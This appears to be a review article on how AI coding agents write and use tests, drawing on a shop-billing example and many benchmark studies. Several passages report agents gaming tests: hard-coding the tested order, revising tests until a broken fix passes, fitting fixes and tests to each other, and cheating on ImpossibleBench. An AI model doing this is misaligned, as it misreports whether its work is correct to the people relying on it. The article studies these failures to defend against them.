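A test is over-specified if it rejects a valid solution. Benchmarks contain many such tests, and someone writing a test from a specification can make a similar mistake by guessing at behaviour the specification leaves open.

The shop's function accepts a 150% coupon and returns a negative bill, which is surely wrong. But the rule doesn't define what should happen instead. The function could raise an error, treat the coupon as 100%, or ignore it. A test that requires an error would reject the other two, so the programmer should ask the owner which behaviour is intended before writing the test.

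Haeri and Ghelichi found models making such guesses when they wrote tests without the full rules. In one task, a function converted Roman numerals to numbers, and the specification ruled out only invalid characters. Some of these tests required an error for "IIII", although the reference solution accepts it as four. In another task, the function turned a positive number into a spreadsheet column name. All three sets of these tests required an error for zero, which the specification didn't cover.

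On three tasks with tricky rules, including the spreadsheet one, tests written without the full rules wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written with them never did. A false rejection is worse when an agent acts on it, because the agent may change correct code to match the invented requirement. In another task, a function had to write one hour as "1h", but the tests required "1h 0m 0s", and the agent changed the code to match.

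To avoid this, a programmer can imagine two correct solutions that work differently and ask whether both would pass the test. The €53 test accepts any function that produces the correct bill, whether it calculates the discount in a separate function, uses a table, or calls another service. The test would be over-specified if it also required `total` to call a function named `discounted_price`.

Staying strictly within the specification leaves important cases untested if nobody wrote them down. Haeri and Ghelichi advise writing a rule for any case you want to test.

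### What tests state badly

Some requirements are clear but hard to test. Naziri and colleagues give the example of cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Its documentation explains how it reads each line of its configuration file, but the program doesn't show how it interpreted a line. A test could check this only indirectly, by exceeding one of the program's limits.

Other requirements have no precise pass mark. The shop's owner might ask for code that a new programmer can understand. A tool can count the lines in a function or flag very short variable names, but an agent can satisfy both checks and still write confusing code, for example by splitting one clear function into five with long, unhelpful names.

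Architecture, the way a program divides its work between parts, is partly testable. For example, a test can check that the website never accesses the payment database directly. But tests can't show whether the division will make next year's changes easy, because nobody has requested those changes yet.

The Thoughtworks article gives an example of how little test coverage reveals about design. Four agent-written versions of a small reporting program had tests covering 99% or 100% of the code. Two had a separate module for each stage of the work, and the other two put everything in one module. A language model ranked the versions with separate modules higher, but the author had given it almost no definition of quality, so the ranking partly reflects the model's default criteria.

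Requirements that depend on taste are the hardest to put in a test. If the owner wants the checkout page to explain the €5 shipping charge in a friendly way, a test can check that the message includes the amount and appears before the customer pays, but the owner has to read the message to judge whether it sounds friendly.

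## Failing tests written by agents from bug reports and specifications

Writing the failing test for the shipping rule took six steps, and an agent can do several of them faster than a person, such as searching the code, preparing the data and running the test. It is less certain that an agent can get the expected result right when it has only a description of the intent. This is easier with a bug report than with a specification, because somebody has already seen the program misbehave and usually says what should have happened.

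### From a bug report to a reproduction test

A reproduction test turns a bug report into a test that fails while the bug is present. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django can attach extra tags to a message. If the tags were an empty string, saving and reloading the message turned them into `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The paper's agent wrote a test that saves and reloads such a message and asserts that the tags are still an empty string.

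The standard benchmark for this task is SWT-bench, which Mündler and colleagues introduced in 2024 using issues from SWE-bench. The agent receives an issue and the old code, and writes a test. The grader then checks that the test is fail-to-pass, meaning that it fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix.

While writing a test, the agent can check that the test fails on the current code, but not that it passes on a correct fix, because no such fix exists yet. A failure is easy to produce, since even a missing import causes one. Much of the work in systems for this task therefore goes into checking whether a test fails for the right reason.

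*Otter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes Otter++, a system that writes five tests for each issue, varying how much of the surrounding code it gives the model. It discards any test that passes on the old code and gives priority to tests that fail at an assertion over tests that crash. With GPT-4o, at least one of the five tests was fail-to-pass for 44% of 449 issues, but the test that Otter++ selected was fail-to-pass for only 37%.

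*Issue2Test* (Nashid, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2025) also uses the failure message. A model proposes several possible causes of the bug, then writes and runs tests based on them. It changes any passing test until it fails, then judges whether each failure matches the report and revises the test if it doesn't. Checking the failure against the report is essential because a test can also fail when its expected value is wrong.

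ReProAgent works in four stages: finding the relevant code, tracing how the bug arises, planning the test, and writing it. A review then compares the report, the test and the run's output to check whether the test targets the reported behaviour, whether the failure follows from the test's logic, and whether the failure looks like the one in the report.

The highest scores in the table below belong to CoHarden, which *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) introduces and which writes a fix along with the test. SWT-bench Lite is a smaller set of issues, and people have checked the issues in SWT-bench Verified. The scores give the share of issues for which each system produced a fail-to-pass test:

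| System | Language model | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent+ (2024) | GPT-4 | 19.2% | Not reported |
| Otter++ (2025) | GPT-4o | 29.0% | 37.4% |
| Issue2Test (2025) | GPT-4o mini | 30.4% | 33.3% |
| OpenHands, a general coding agent | GPT-5-mini | 38.0% | 62.4% |
| ReProAgent (2026) | GPT-5-mini | 58.4% | 70.3% |
| CoHarden (2026) | GPT-5-mini | 64.1% | 78.9% |

Newer models explain much of the rise. OpenHands scored 27.7% on Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than half its score with GPT-5-mini. With the same model, ReProAgent beat OpenHands by 20 percentage points on Lite and 8 on Verified, so the method matters too.

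The scores are not perfectly comparable, because ReProAgent's Lite score covers 267 issues, while those of Otter and Issue2Test cover 276. CoHarden's score may not be the record, because the company LogicStar announced 84% on Verified in September 2025. Results also vary by project. ReProAgent reproduced 22 of 24 issues in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, but only 6 of 28 in the documentation tool Sphinx.

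### Rigorous, lax and misaligned tests

SWT-bench counts a test as successful if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. Such a test may still accept any number of wrong fixes. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* calls a fail-to-pass test "lax" if it accepts many wrong fixes that the developers' test rejects, and "rigorous" if it accepts few. The paper calls a test "misaligned" if it rejects the correct fix.

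Here is one of each for the shop. The wrong fix is the one that charges shipping on every order with a coupon:

| Test | Current code | Wrong fix | Correct fix | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total(60, 20) == 53` and `total(62.50, 20) == 50` | Fails | Fails | Passes | Rigorous |
| `total(60, 20) != 48` | Fails | Passes | Passes | Lax |
| `total(62.50, 20) == 55` | Fails | Passes | Fails | Misaligned |

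The lax test only checks that the code does not produce the known wrong bill. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a test with the same flaw. SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library, left out brackets when it printed certain fractions, and the lax test only checked that the output differed from the faulty text.

To measure how common lax tests are, the researchers collected 1,104 fail-to-pass tests from four systems and had a language model write plausible wrong fixes for the same issues. For half of the tests, at least 20% of these fixes passed the generated test but failed the developers' test. The model saw the tests and tried to write fixes that would pass them, so ordinary mistakes would probably pass less often.

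When the researchers gave a repair agent the rigorous half of the tests, the share of issues it fixed rose by 8.5 percentage points, while the lax half made no difference.

### What filtering patches gains and loses

A team can also use generated tests to decide which of an agent's patches to trust. Ahmed and colleagues took patches from 22 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and kept only those that passed Otter++'s tests. For the system then in third place, precision, the share of kept patches that were correct, rose from 60.8% to 91.9%. Recall, the share of correct patches that were kept, fell to 33%.

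Of every 1,000 patches from that system, about 608 would be correct and 392 wrong. The filter would keep about 201 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so it would remove nearly all the wrong patches but also about 407 correct ones.

The loss of correct patches is unsurprising, because Otter++ produced a fail-to-pass test for only 37% of issues. For the others, the test often fails regardless of the patch. This kind of filter is useful for choosing which patches to review first, but a patch that fails it may well be correct. Newer systems produce valid tests for most issues, so they should reject far fewer correct patches.

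"Correct" here means that the patch passed SWE-bench's own tests, which also accept some wrong patches.

### Writing the test and the fix together

Programmers often write a bug fix and its test at the same time, and reviewers at Google preferred AI-written fixes that came with a test. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro write both the fix and the test. They told it to write the test first, the fix first, or the two in any order, and it made 20 attempts at each of 120 bugs under each set of instructions.

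An agent that wrote both fixes and tests fixed about as many bugs as one that wrote only fixes, and reproduced about as many as one that wrote only tests. When it could choose the order, it usually started with the fix.

But passing the agent's own test was only weak evidence that a fix was correct. In some completed attempts, the agent's test failed on the old code and passed with its fix, which is all an agent can check for itself. Only 45% of those fixes also passed the developers' test, or 53% when the agent had to write its test first, though both rates are well above the 17–18% across all attempts. Asking a language model whether the test's failure matched the bug report added at most two percentage points.

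When Cheng and colleagues inspected failed attempts, the most common problem was that the patch contained no test. Usually the agent had written one, treated it as temporary and deleted it before finishing. They also found that agents had fitted a fix to their own test, or a test to their own fix. Agents could also revise a test until it passed on a broken fix, or abandon a correct fix because of an unrelated test error.

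The misaligned shipping test shows how a fix can pass its test when both are wrong. Suppose the agent thinks that a coupon always cancels free shipping. It writes a test that expects €55 for €62.50 of goods with a 20% coupon, and the test fails because the current code returns €50. The agent then charges shipping on every order with a coupon, and the test passes, even though the customer should have paid €50.

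*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* looks for signs of such shared mistakes in 433 issues for which an agent wrote both a test and a fix. The fix was wrong for 38.3% of the issues, and the test was wrong for 27.7%. If these errors were independent, the fix and the test would both be wrong for about 10.6% of the issues (0.383 × 0.277), but both were wrong for 19.9%.

The researchers suggest that a shared misinterpretation causes the excess. Misinterpretation probably causes some of it, but difficulty must also contribute. A confusing report or a complicated program makes both tasks harder, so even two agents working separately would tend to fail on the same issues.

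For another 80 issues, the agent's test was valid but also passed on the agent's wrong fix, so the agent stopped too early.

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues found the same problem in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (2026, first posted in 2025). They counted how often an agent's patch passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the benchmark's tests. For SWE-agent, this happened in 17–26% of the tasks for which it produced a patch, or 18–30% in a second analysis. For Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, it happened in 4–5%.

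Fewer of Agentless's patches passed its own tests, which left fewer chances for a passing test to mislead, so its lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that it wrote better tests. The study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents' tests reproduced the bug in only 41–57% of tasks. Newer models reproduce more bugs, but the results for joint generation show that the problem remains.

### Hardening the test against wrong fixes

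CoHarden tries to prevent both shared misreadings and lax tests:

1. The agent writes a reproduction test before any fix, and may not change the program's code.
2. It then writes a fix and revises the test, so that the test fails without the fix and passes with it.
3. A language model writes up to 12 faulty variants of the fix. Some hide the symptom, some fix only part of the bug, some work only for particular inputs, and some replace the intended behaviour with another.
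4. The system runs the variants against the new test and the previous one. If the new test accepts more than 20% of the variants while the previous test rejects them, the agent has to strengthen it.
5. The agent repeats the last three steps for up to five rounds.

For the shop, a variant that charges shipping on every order with a coupon might prompt the agent to add the €62.50 order.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* compares the full method with versions that leave out one or both parts, all running GPT-5-mini:

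| Version | Issues fixed | Fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test and fix together, with neither addition | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Test first, no hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Hardening, but no test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Test first and hardening | 69.4% | 78.9% |

The version that wrote the test first but skipped the hardening produced the most fail-to-pass tests but the fewest correct fixes, so anyone choosing a system by its SWT-bench score alone would pick it.

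With Claude Opus 4.5, the full method fixed 78.7% of issues, compared with 70.8% for an agent that simply wrote both.

The method has no correct test to compare with, so it compares each new test with the previous one. If both accept the same wrong fix, the measure in the fourth step doesn't detect it. The researchers acknowledge that the test and the fix can still converge on a shared error.

### Tests for a whole specification

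A bug report points to one faulty behaviour, but a specification contains many requirements, so the agent has to decide which situations to test. TestSuiteBench, the benchmark Egashira and colleagues built by breaking one requirement at a time, measures how well agents do this when given only the specification. It covers 165 command-line applications, with an average of 74 mutants per application. The specifications are detailed, with a median length of about 5,600 words.

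A test is valid if it passes on the original application. The researchers also had the same models write the applications from the specifications, and ran the reference tests on the results:

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants detected | Reference tests its own application passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
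| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests were valid, so the agents mostly understood what the applications should do. But they tested too little of it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained. When it also had the working application, 98.4% of its tests were valid, but the share of mutants it detected rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

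Some tests triggered the faulty behaviour but checked too little of the output. One application generated completion scripts, which help users finish typing a command, for several command shells, including Zsh and Elvish. A mutant produced a Zsh script when the user asked for an Elvish one. Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the commands, so the Zsh script passed.

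Combining different models' tests helps only a little. The suites from Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together detected 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5's suite alone, counted the same way.

The benchmark is deliberately hard. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one reference test detects the mutant, so a suite that misses many of them can still catch faults that affect more of the program. The benchmark was built so that its reference suites detect every mutant, which ordinary human-written suites would not do.

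In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) compared unit tests written by agents with those written by people. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. On average, each agent's suites detected more mutants than the human suites. The agents' lead was large on projects with under 1,000 lines of code and shrank as project size increased. In the largest group, only Claude Code was still far ahead, and Codex was about level with the human suites. The projects in that group had at most 10,000 lines, which is small for commercial software.

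Much of the lead came from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as the human programmers, but each of its tests covered 2.2 lines of code on average, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for a Codex test.

This comparison also gave the agents an easier task, because they could read and run the code they were testing, but that access let them copy its mistakes. In 11% of 675 runs, Codex kept assertions with a faulty basis, and some of these preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong.

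*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 test-writing tasks that are closer to a programmer's everyday requests. Each task briefly states what to test, and the agent has to work out which cases matter. A test suite is accepted only if it fails when a stub replaces the relevant code and covers every case that experts consider essential. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded on 44% of the tasks, and even the strongest models missed edge cases.

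### Checks for a single requirement

An agent can miss a requirement because it writes too few tests. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) rule out this explanation in *SpecGuardBench* by having the agent check one requirement at a time. In each of the benchmark's 291 tasks, drawn from 13 Python projects, the agent receives the requirement, the project and a working implementation, and writes both the checks and the inputs to run them on.

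The grader then runs the checks on three kinds of program: the correct one, one that violates the requirement in a way the project's own tests miss, and at least one alternative that still meets the requirement. The agent's work counts as "faithful" if the checks reject the violation and accept all the others:

| Model | Rejected the violation | Rejected an acceptable program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
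| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol would rank well ahead of GLM-5.3 on a benchmark that counted only detected violations, but the two are about equal when false alarms are also counted.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the false alarms to checks that test for more than the requirement covers. Their scoring is strict about this because each alternative program meets the requirement under test but breaks a neighbouring one. In the shop example, a check of the free-shipping threshold would raise a false alarm if it rejected a program that applies the threshold correctly but fails to mark single-use coupons as spent. Such a check is too broad for its stated purpose, though the shop's owner might still want to know about the coupon bug.

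On a subset of 100 tasks, three of the four agents rejected the fully correct program in at most 4% of cases, so most of their false alarms came from the alternatives. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected the correct program in 15% of cases, an error that is harder to justify than rejecting an alternative.

Violations were often missed because the checks were weak, not because the inputs were poorly chosen. The researchers reran the checks on inputs known to expose the violation, wherever the checks and inputs were compatible. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, about three-quarters of the missed violations still went undetected.

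The researchers then gave the agents the faulty program to read instead of the correct one, as often happens when an agent tests newly written code. They kept the requirement the same and still instructed the agents to follow it over the code. Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points across the four agents, with Claude Opus 5 dropping from 52% to 21%.

The agents went wrong in two ways. When their checks rejected the faulty program, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 tended to assume that the checks were wrong, so they detected far fewer violations. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to blame the program and detected nearly as many violations as before. But their checks now rejected the correct program much more often (29% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 4%), so an agent that is willing to call code wrong does not necessarily know how the code should behave.

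### What a person has to supply

Agents are good at turning a clear statement of behaviour into a test that runs. When they fail because they lack information about the code, they can often look it up. Ceka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 30 tests for each of 50 issues, with and without pointers to the code most likely to contain the bug. The pointers, found by an automatic search, raised the number of successful tests from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. For one SymPy issue, the number of successful tests rose from 1 to all 30.

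But when a description leaves out the intended behaviour, somebody has to write it down or at least answer the agent's questions about it. In a related experiment, for 11 of the 50 issues, every setting failed even with 40 attempts each, which the researchers attribute to vague descriptions. Similarly, when Egashira and colleagues replaced their specifications with the developers' own documentation for 30 applications, the share of mutants that GPT-5.6 Sol detected fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

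A person also needs to check the expected results, which doesn't require reading the test code. The agent can list its cases in plain words, such as "A customer who buys €62.50 of goods with a 20% coupon pays €55". The shop's owner can see that this is wrong, even though the fix passes the test. Ideally, the owner works out the amount before seeing the agent's answer.

Such a list can't show which cases are missing. To find them, the owner or a programmer has to go through the specification clause by clause and ask which case would fail if the code ignored that clause. The words "after discounts", for example, need a case with a coupon.

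## Retrying against the failing test

The shop now has a test that fails because the code breaks the rule, and the agent can try again. The second attempt is worth making mainly because the agent has new information. *PAUSE* (2026) restored 223 failed attempts at programming tasks to the point before the agent's first edit. Agents solved 9 of the tasks when they simply continued from there, and 79 when they were given a plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

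For the shop, the programmer could send the agent this message:

> Goods worth €50 or more after discounts ship free; otherwise shipping costs €5. The function `total` breaks this rule. For €60 of goods with a 20% coupon, it returns 48 instead of 53, so `test_coupon_can_take_order_below_free_shipping` fails. Correct `total` so that it follows the rule for every order. Do not change any tests. If you think a test contradicts the rule, stop and explain why.

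The rule specifies what the agent should do with every order beyond the one in the test, and the failure message gives the agent a specific bill to trace through the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how much such details help by giving agents one chance to repair work that had failed hidden tests. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of the failures when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test.

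The last two sentences of the message are there because stricter prompts and permission to stop reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench, at least for some models. Locking the test files, or comparing them with the originals afterwards, is safer than relying on the instruction alone.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, automate a similar retry for bug reports:

1. One agent writes a test from the report without seeing any attempted fix. The system accepts the test only if it runs properly and fails on the current code.
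2. The system freezes the test. A second agent writes a fix and may change only the program's source code.
3. The system applies the fix to a clean copy of the original code, runs the test and returns the output.
4. If the test fails, the second agent revises its fix, up to five times. It may also submit a fix that still fails if it believes the test is wrong.
5. A pass ends the loop, and the benchmark's hidden tests then decide whether the fix is correct.

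In one Django case, the first fix checked an argument's type only when the argument was not empty, so it accepted an empty list. The frozen test required an error for an empty list. The agent saw the failure and corrected the condition.

For the shop, a person who knows the rule replaces the first agent. The shop has no official hidden tests, so the programmer also has to decide what counts as done.

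### A correction or a special case

The agent can make the new test pass by correcting the comparison:

```python
def total(goods, coupon=0):
    discounted = goods * (100 - coupon) / 100
    shipping = 0 if discounted >= 50 else 5
    return discounted + shipping
```

It can also pass by treating one order specially:

```python
def total(goods, coupon=0):
    if goods == 60 and coupon == 20:
        return 53
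    shipping = 0 if goods >= 50 else 5
    return goods * (100 - coupon) / 100 + shipping
```

To tell these apart, the programmer holds back a second case that the agent never sees. Goods of €55 with a 10% coupon cost €49.50 after the discount, so the customer owes €54.50 with shipping. The special-case version returns €49.50.

The kept-back case works best alongside the other tests, because each catches different mistakes:

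| Version of `total` | €60, 20% off: expects €53 (new test) | €62.50, 20% off: expects €50 (boundary test) | €100, no coupon: expects €100 (old test) | €55, 10% off: expects €54.50 (kept back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special case for one order | Passes | Passes | Passes | €49.50, fails |
| Shipping on every order with a coupon | Passes | €55, fails | Passes | Passes |
| Right calculation, but `coupon` is no longer optional | Passes | Passes | Error, fails | Passes |
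| Correct | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The third version makes the coupon a required argument, which is an easy mistake when rewriting the function. All the tests with a coupon pass, but the old tests call `total(100)` and `total(30)` without one, so Python reports a missing argument.

The kept-back case should differ from the visible one in both price and coupon. If the programmer had kept back €60 with a 25% coupon, a patch that charged shipping on every €60 order would have passed.

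If the kept-back case fails, the programmer can show it to the agent, but it then becomes a visible test and the programmer needs a new kept-back case. The rule makes one easy to write. For example, goods of €70 with a 30% coupon should cost €54.

The retry is done when the new test, the boundary test, the old tests and the kept-back case all pass and the test files are unchanged. Even then, somebody should read the patch, because a few tests can't rule out every special case. In a function this short, an `if` statement containing the numbers from the test is hard to miss.

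Special cases may be rare when a correct solution is achievable. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs code against visible tests. Three software engineers inspected 800 of its runs and found only seven in which it had gamed the tests. ImpossibleBench found far higher rates, but no correct program could pass its tests.

Retries can also break code that worked. Cuadron and Gupta tested agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Allowing one repair attempt after every failed request raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of chains in which a passing test later broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points. A programmer should therefore run the old tests after every attempt and save each version, because the last one may not be the best.

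### Continuing or starting afresh

A fresh start can mean opening a new conversation, restoring the original code, or both. There is stronger evidence for restoring the code.

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) collected code that agents had submitted as complete although it failed hidden tests, and gave it to other agents in new conversations with the original request. On the larger of its two sets of tasks, the agents' solve rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from clean code. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, fell from 72% to 20%. The inherited code was often nearly right, with half of the versions passing at least 98% of the hidden tests.

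No agent discarded the changes it inherited, though any of them could have. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

These agents had no sign that the code was wrong, but an agent retrying against a failing test does, so the harm should be smaller in a retry, though perhaps not zero. GPT-6 Sol named the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs the researchers examined, so noticing a fault wasn't always enough to fix it.

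The evidence on keeping the old conversation is weaker and more mixed. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model made a few quick attempts at programming exercises and then switched to slower reasoning. In one comparison, it solved 111 of the 120 remaining exercises when the reasoning began in a fresh conversation, and 107 of 121 when it kept the failed attempts. The paper describes starting fresh as a likely modest benefit of unproven size. Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, in which more context from a failed attempt could make recovery harder.

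A failed attempt may also contain useful work. In *PAUSE*, agents that kept their earlier investigation solved 79 of the 223 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans. Agents that started over with the same plans solved 81, but made twice as many calls to the model. The saved investigations ended before the first edit, though, so they contained no wrong code.

Deleting all trace of a failure can cause a different problem. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) removed a failed exchange from the conversation, and follow-up tests showed that the agent could fail to stop. The paper then tried keeping the exchange and adding guidance in a new message.

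TDFlow starts every new patch from the original code, so the agent doesn't have to build on a wrong attempt. The agent can still learn from its earlier patches, because it receives them along with the tests each one failed and a report on the cause of each failure.

Whether to restart also depends on the remaining budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes). *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has used 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens. A restart leaves 55,000 and discards everything the agent has learned about the code, so it is worthwhile only if a new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within that budget.

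The shipping error is in a single comparison, so the agent can reasonably continue in the same conversation. If the next attempt fails because of the same misreading, the programmer should restore the original code and open a new conversation with the rule, the test and a line about what went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that runs in which the agent kept repairing the wrong problem made up 24% of the failed runs it studied but 39% of the wasted work, which is a reason not to wait much longer. The paper recommends checking the diagnosis before another repair.

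### Test-first work when the agent writes the tests

Even if a failing test helps an agent correct its code, experiments have so far found little or no benefit from simply telling agents to write failing tests first. This practice, called test-driven development, does have some support among human programmers. Han and colleagues cite a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft in which it reduced defect density by up to 90% and increased development time by up to 35%.

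The Thoughtworks article *TDD inside the agent loop* reports a small experiment with three programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several programs for each task, some with instructions to follow TDD and some without. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs without knowing how Sonnet had produced them. On the small and medium tasks, programs written without TDD usually took the top two places. On the largest task, they came first and last, with the TDD programs in between. Mutation scores did not differ meaningfully between the two groups.

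The TDD runs used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, but their cost rose by less than that because much of the total was cached text, which is cheaper to reread.

The experiment is small. Three of its five rounds of comparison used the same medium task and the same two programs written without TDD, so a single good program could win repeatedly. Opus also had little guidance on what counted as quality, and none of the TDD runs followed the method perfectly.

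Opus's review of the session records suggests a possible reason for the result. Without TDD, Sonnet planned the whole design before writing any code. With TDD, it built the design one test at a time, and any behaviour it didn't think to test was missing from the program. One TDD program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and one of its tests passed only if the program made that mistake.

In *agentic testing*, Luu compared testing techniques on a much larger scale. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the Zstandard data-compression format in Rust. Luu tried 26 instructions, such as "Use test-driven development", and four longer sets of guidance. Luu ran each of these 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how many programs passed every hidden test.

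Telling agents to use TDD worked worse than giving them no testing instructions. The agents did write about twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before writing much of the program, which never happened without testing instructions. But they rarely worked in the small steps that TDD calls for, and many of the extra tests were weak.

For example, Zstandard can split data into four streams. The agents often tested this with four identical streams, so a program that put them in the wrong sequence would still pass. An order of €100 with a 20% coupon is an equally weak test of the shipping rule.

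Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact ranking, because no instruction did much better than the others. In a later version of the article, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu reports similar results for an email protocol, with 40 runs per instruction.

A short set of instructions that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. At the start, Luu asked the agent to list likely mistakes and alternative interpretations, then find a check whose result would differ between them. The shop's programmer chose the €60 order the same way. The agents didn't follow all of Luu's instructions, though, and the lead may be due to chance.

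The third study, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks are repairs to existing projects. When the models could choose whether to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files for only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%.

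Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models and repeated all 500 tasks:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
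| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the tests were useless. The 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of six points would matter. The agents also didn't always follow the new instruction, and they could still run the project's existing tests.

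Many of the agents' test files contained more print statements than assertions, so the agent had to judge for itself whether the output was right. The files may have helped the agents explore the code, but they often included no expected result.

In all three studies, the agent took the test's expected results from the same request it used to write the code, so writing the test first gave it no new information about what the person wanted.

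### Wrong tests send repairs the wrong way

A wrong test can be worse than none, as Tao and colleagues found by changing who wrote the tests. They had a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol repair issues from SWE-bench Verified, using the frozen-test procedure. The second column gives the share of tests that were fail-to-pass:

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Issues fixed by Qwen | Issues fixed by GPT-5.6 Sol |
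|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | Not reported |
| Qwen, after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| The project's developers | All | 69.4% | 89.7% |

The repair agent fixed fewer issues with tests from the untrained Qwen model than with no test, even though it had up to five extra attempts. A correct first fix can fail an invalid test, and the agent may then replace that fix with a wrong one.

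Even a valid test may cover too little. On SWE-bench Pro, tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own success rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the developers' tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests helped less because each set targeted a single behaviour, while SWE-bench Pro tasks tend to require several.

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports both large gains and signs of harm from test feedback. Agents built 20 web applications, such as online shops, from written requests and human-written tests. Some agents could not run the tests. For others, a language model operated the application in a browser, judged whether each test passed, and reported failures for the agent to repair.

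This feedback raised the more capable models' average scores by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, for example, rose from 67.8% to 91.5% when it could decide when to test. The agents without feedback had the same tests to read, so the gain came from running them and repairing the failures.

The results were different when the weaker model Qwen3.5 both built the applications and judged the tests. In two of the three ways of organising the work, its score fell from 75.0% to 74.2% and 70.6%, although differences this small may be due to chance. The tests' expected results were sound, but Qwen3.5's verdicts were often wrong. It would try to click a button with an invalid command and then report that the application was broken. In one case, this mistake used up all five repair attempts.

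The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the tests while Qwen3.5 kept writing the code. Scores rose to between 81.8% and 84.4%. The share of test runs reported as failures fell from 56% to 21%, and the share of features the agent abandoned fell from 49% to 12%. So before sending a failure back to an agent, somebody should check that the program caused it, not the test or the software running the test.

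### Tests that people write or approve

In the shop's method, unlike in most of these experiments, a person works out the expected result before the agent tries again. There is little direct evidence for this method. A proper experiment would start with code that passes its tests but does the wrong thing. People would write a failing test based on what they wanted, the agent would retry, and the researchers would check the result with separate tests. The experiment should also include agents that receive the same correction in plain words, to show whether the test adds anything. None of the studies above does all of this.

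TDFlow shows that agents can make good use of human-written tests. With GPT-5 writing the repairs, it solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified when it had the developers' tests, compared with 68.0% when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests. But the developers' tests were also the measure of success, so the 94.3% shows how often the system could pass tests it was able to run, and is weaker evidence of how the code would behave in other cases.

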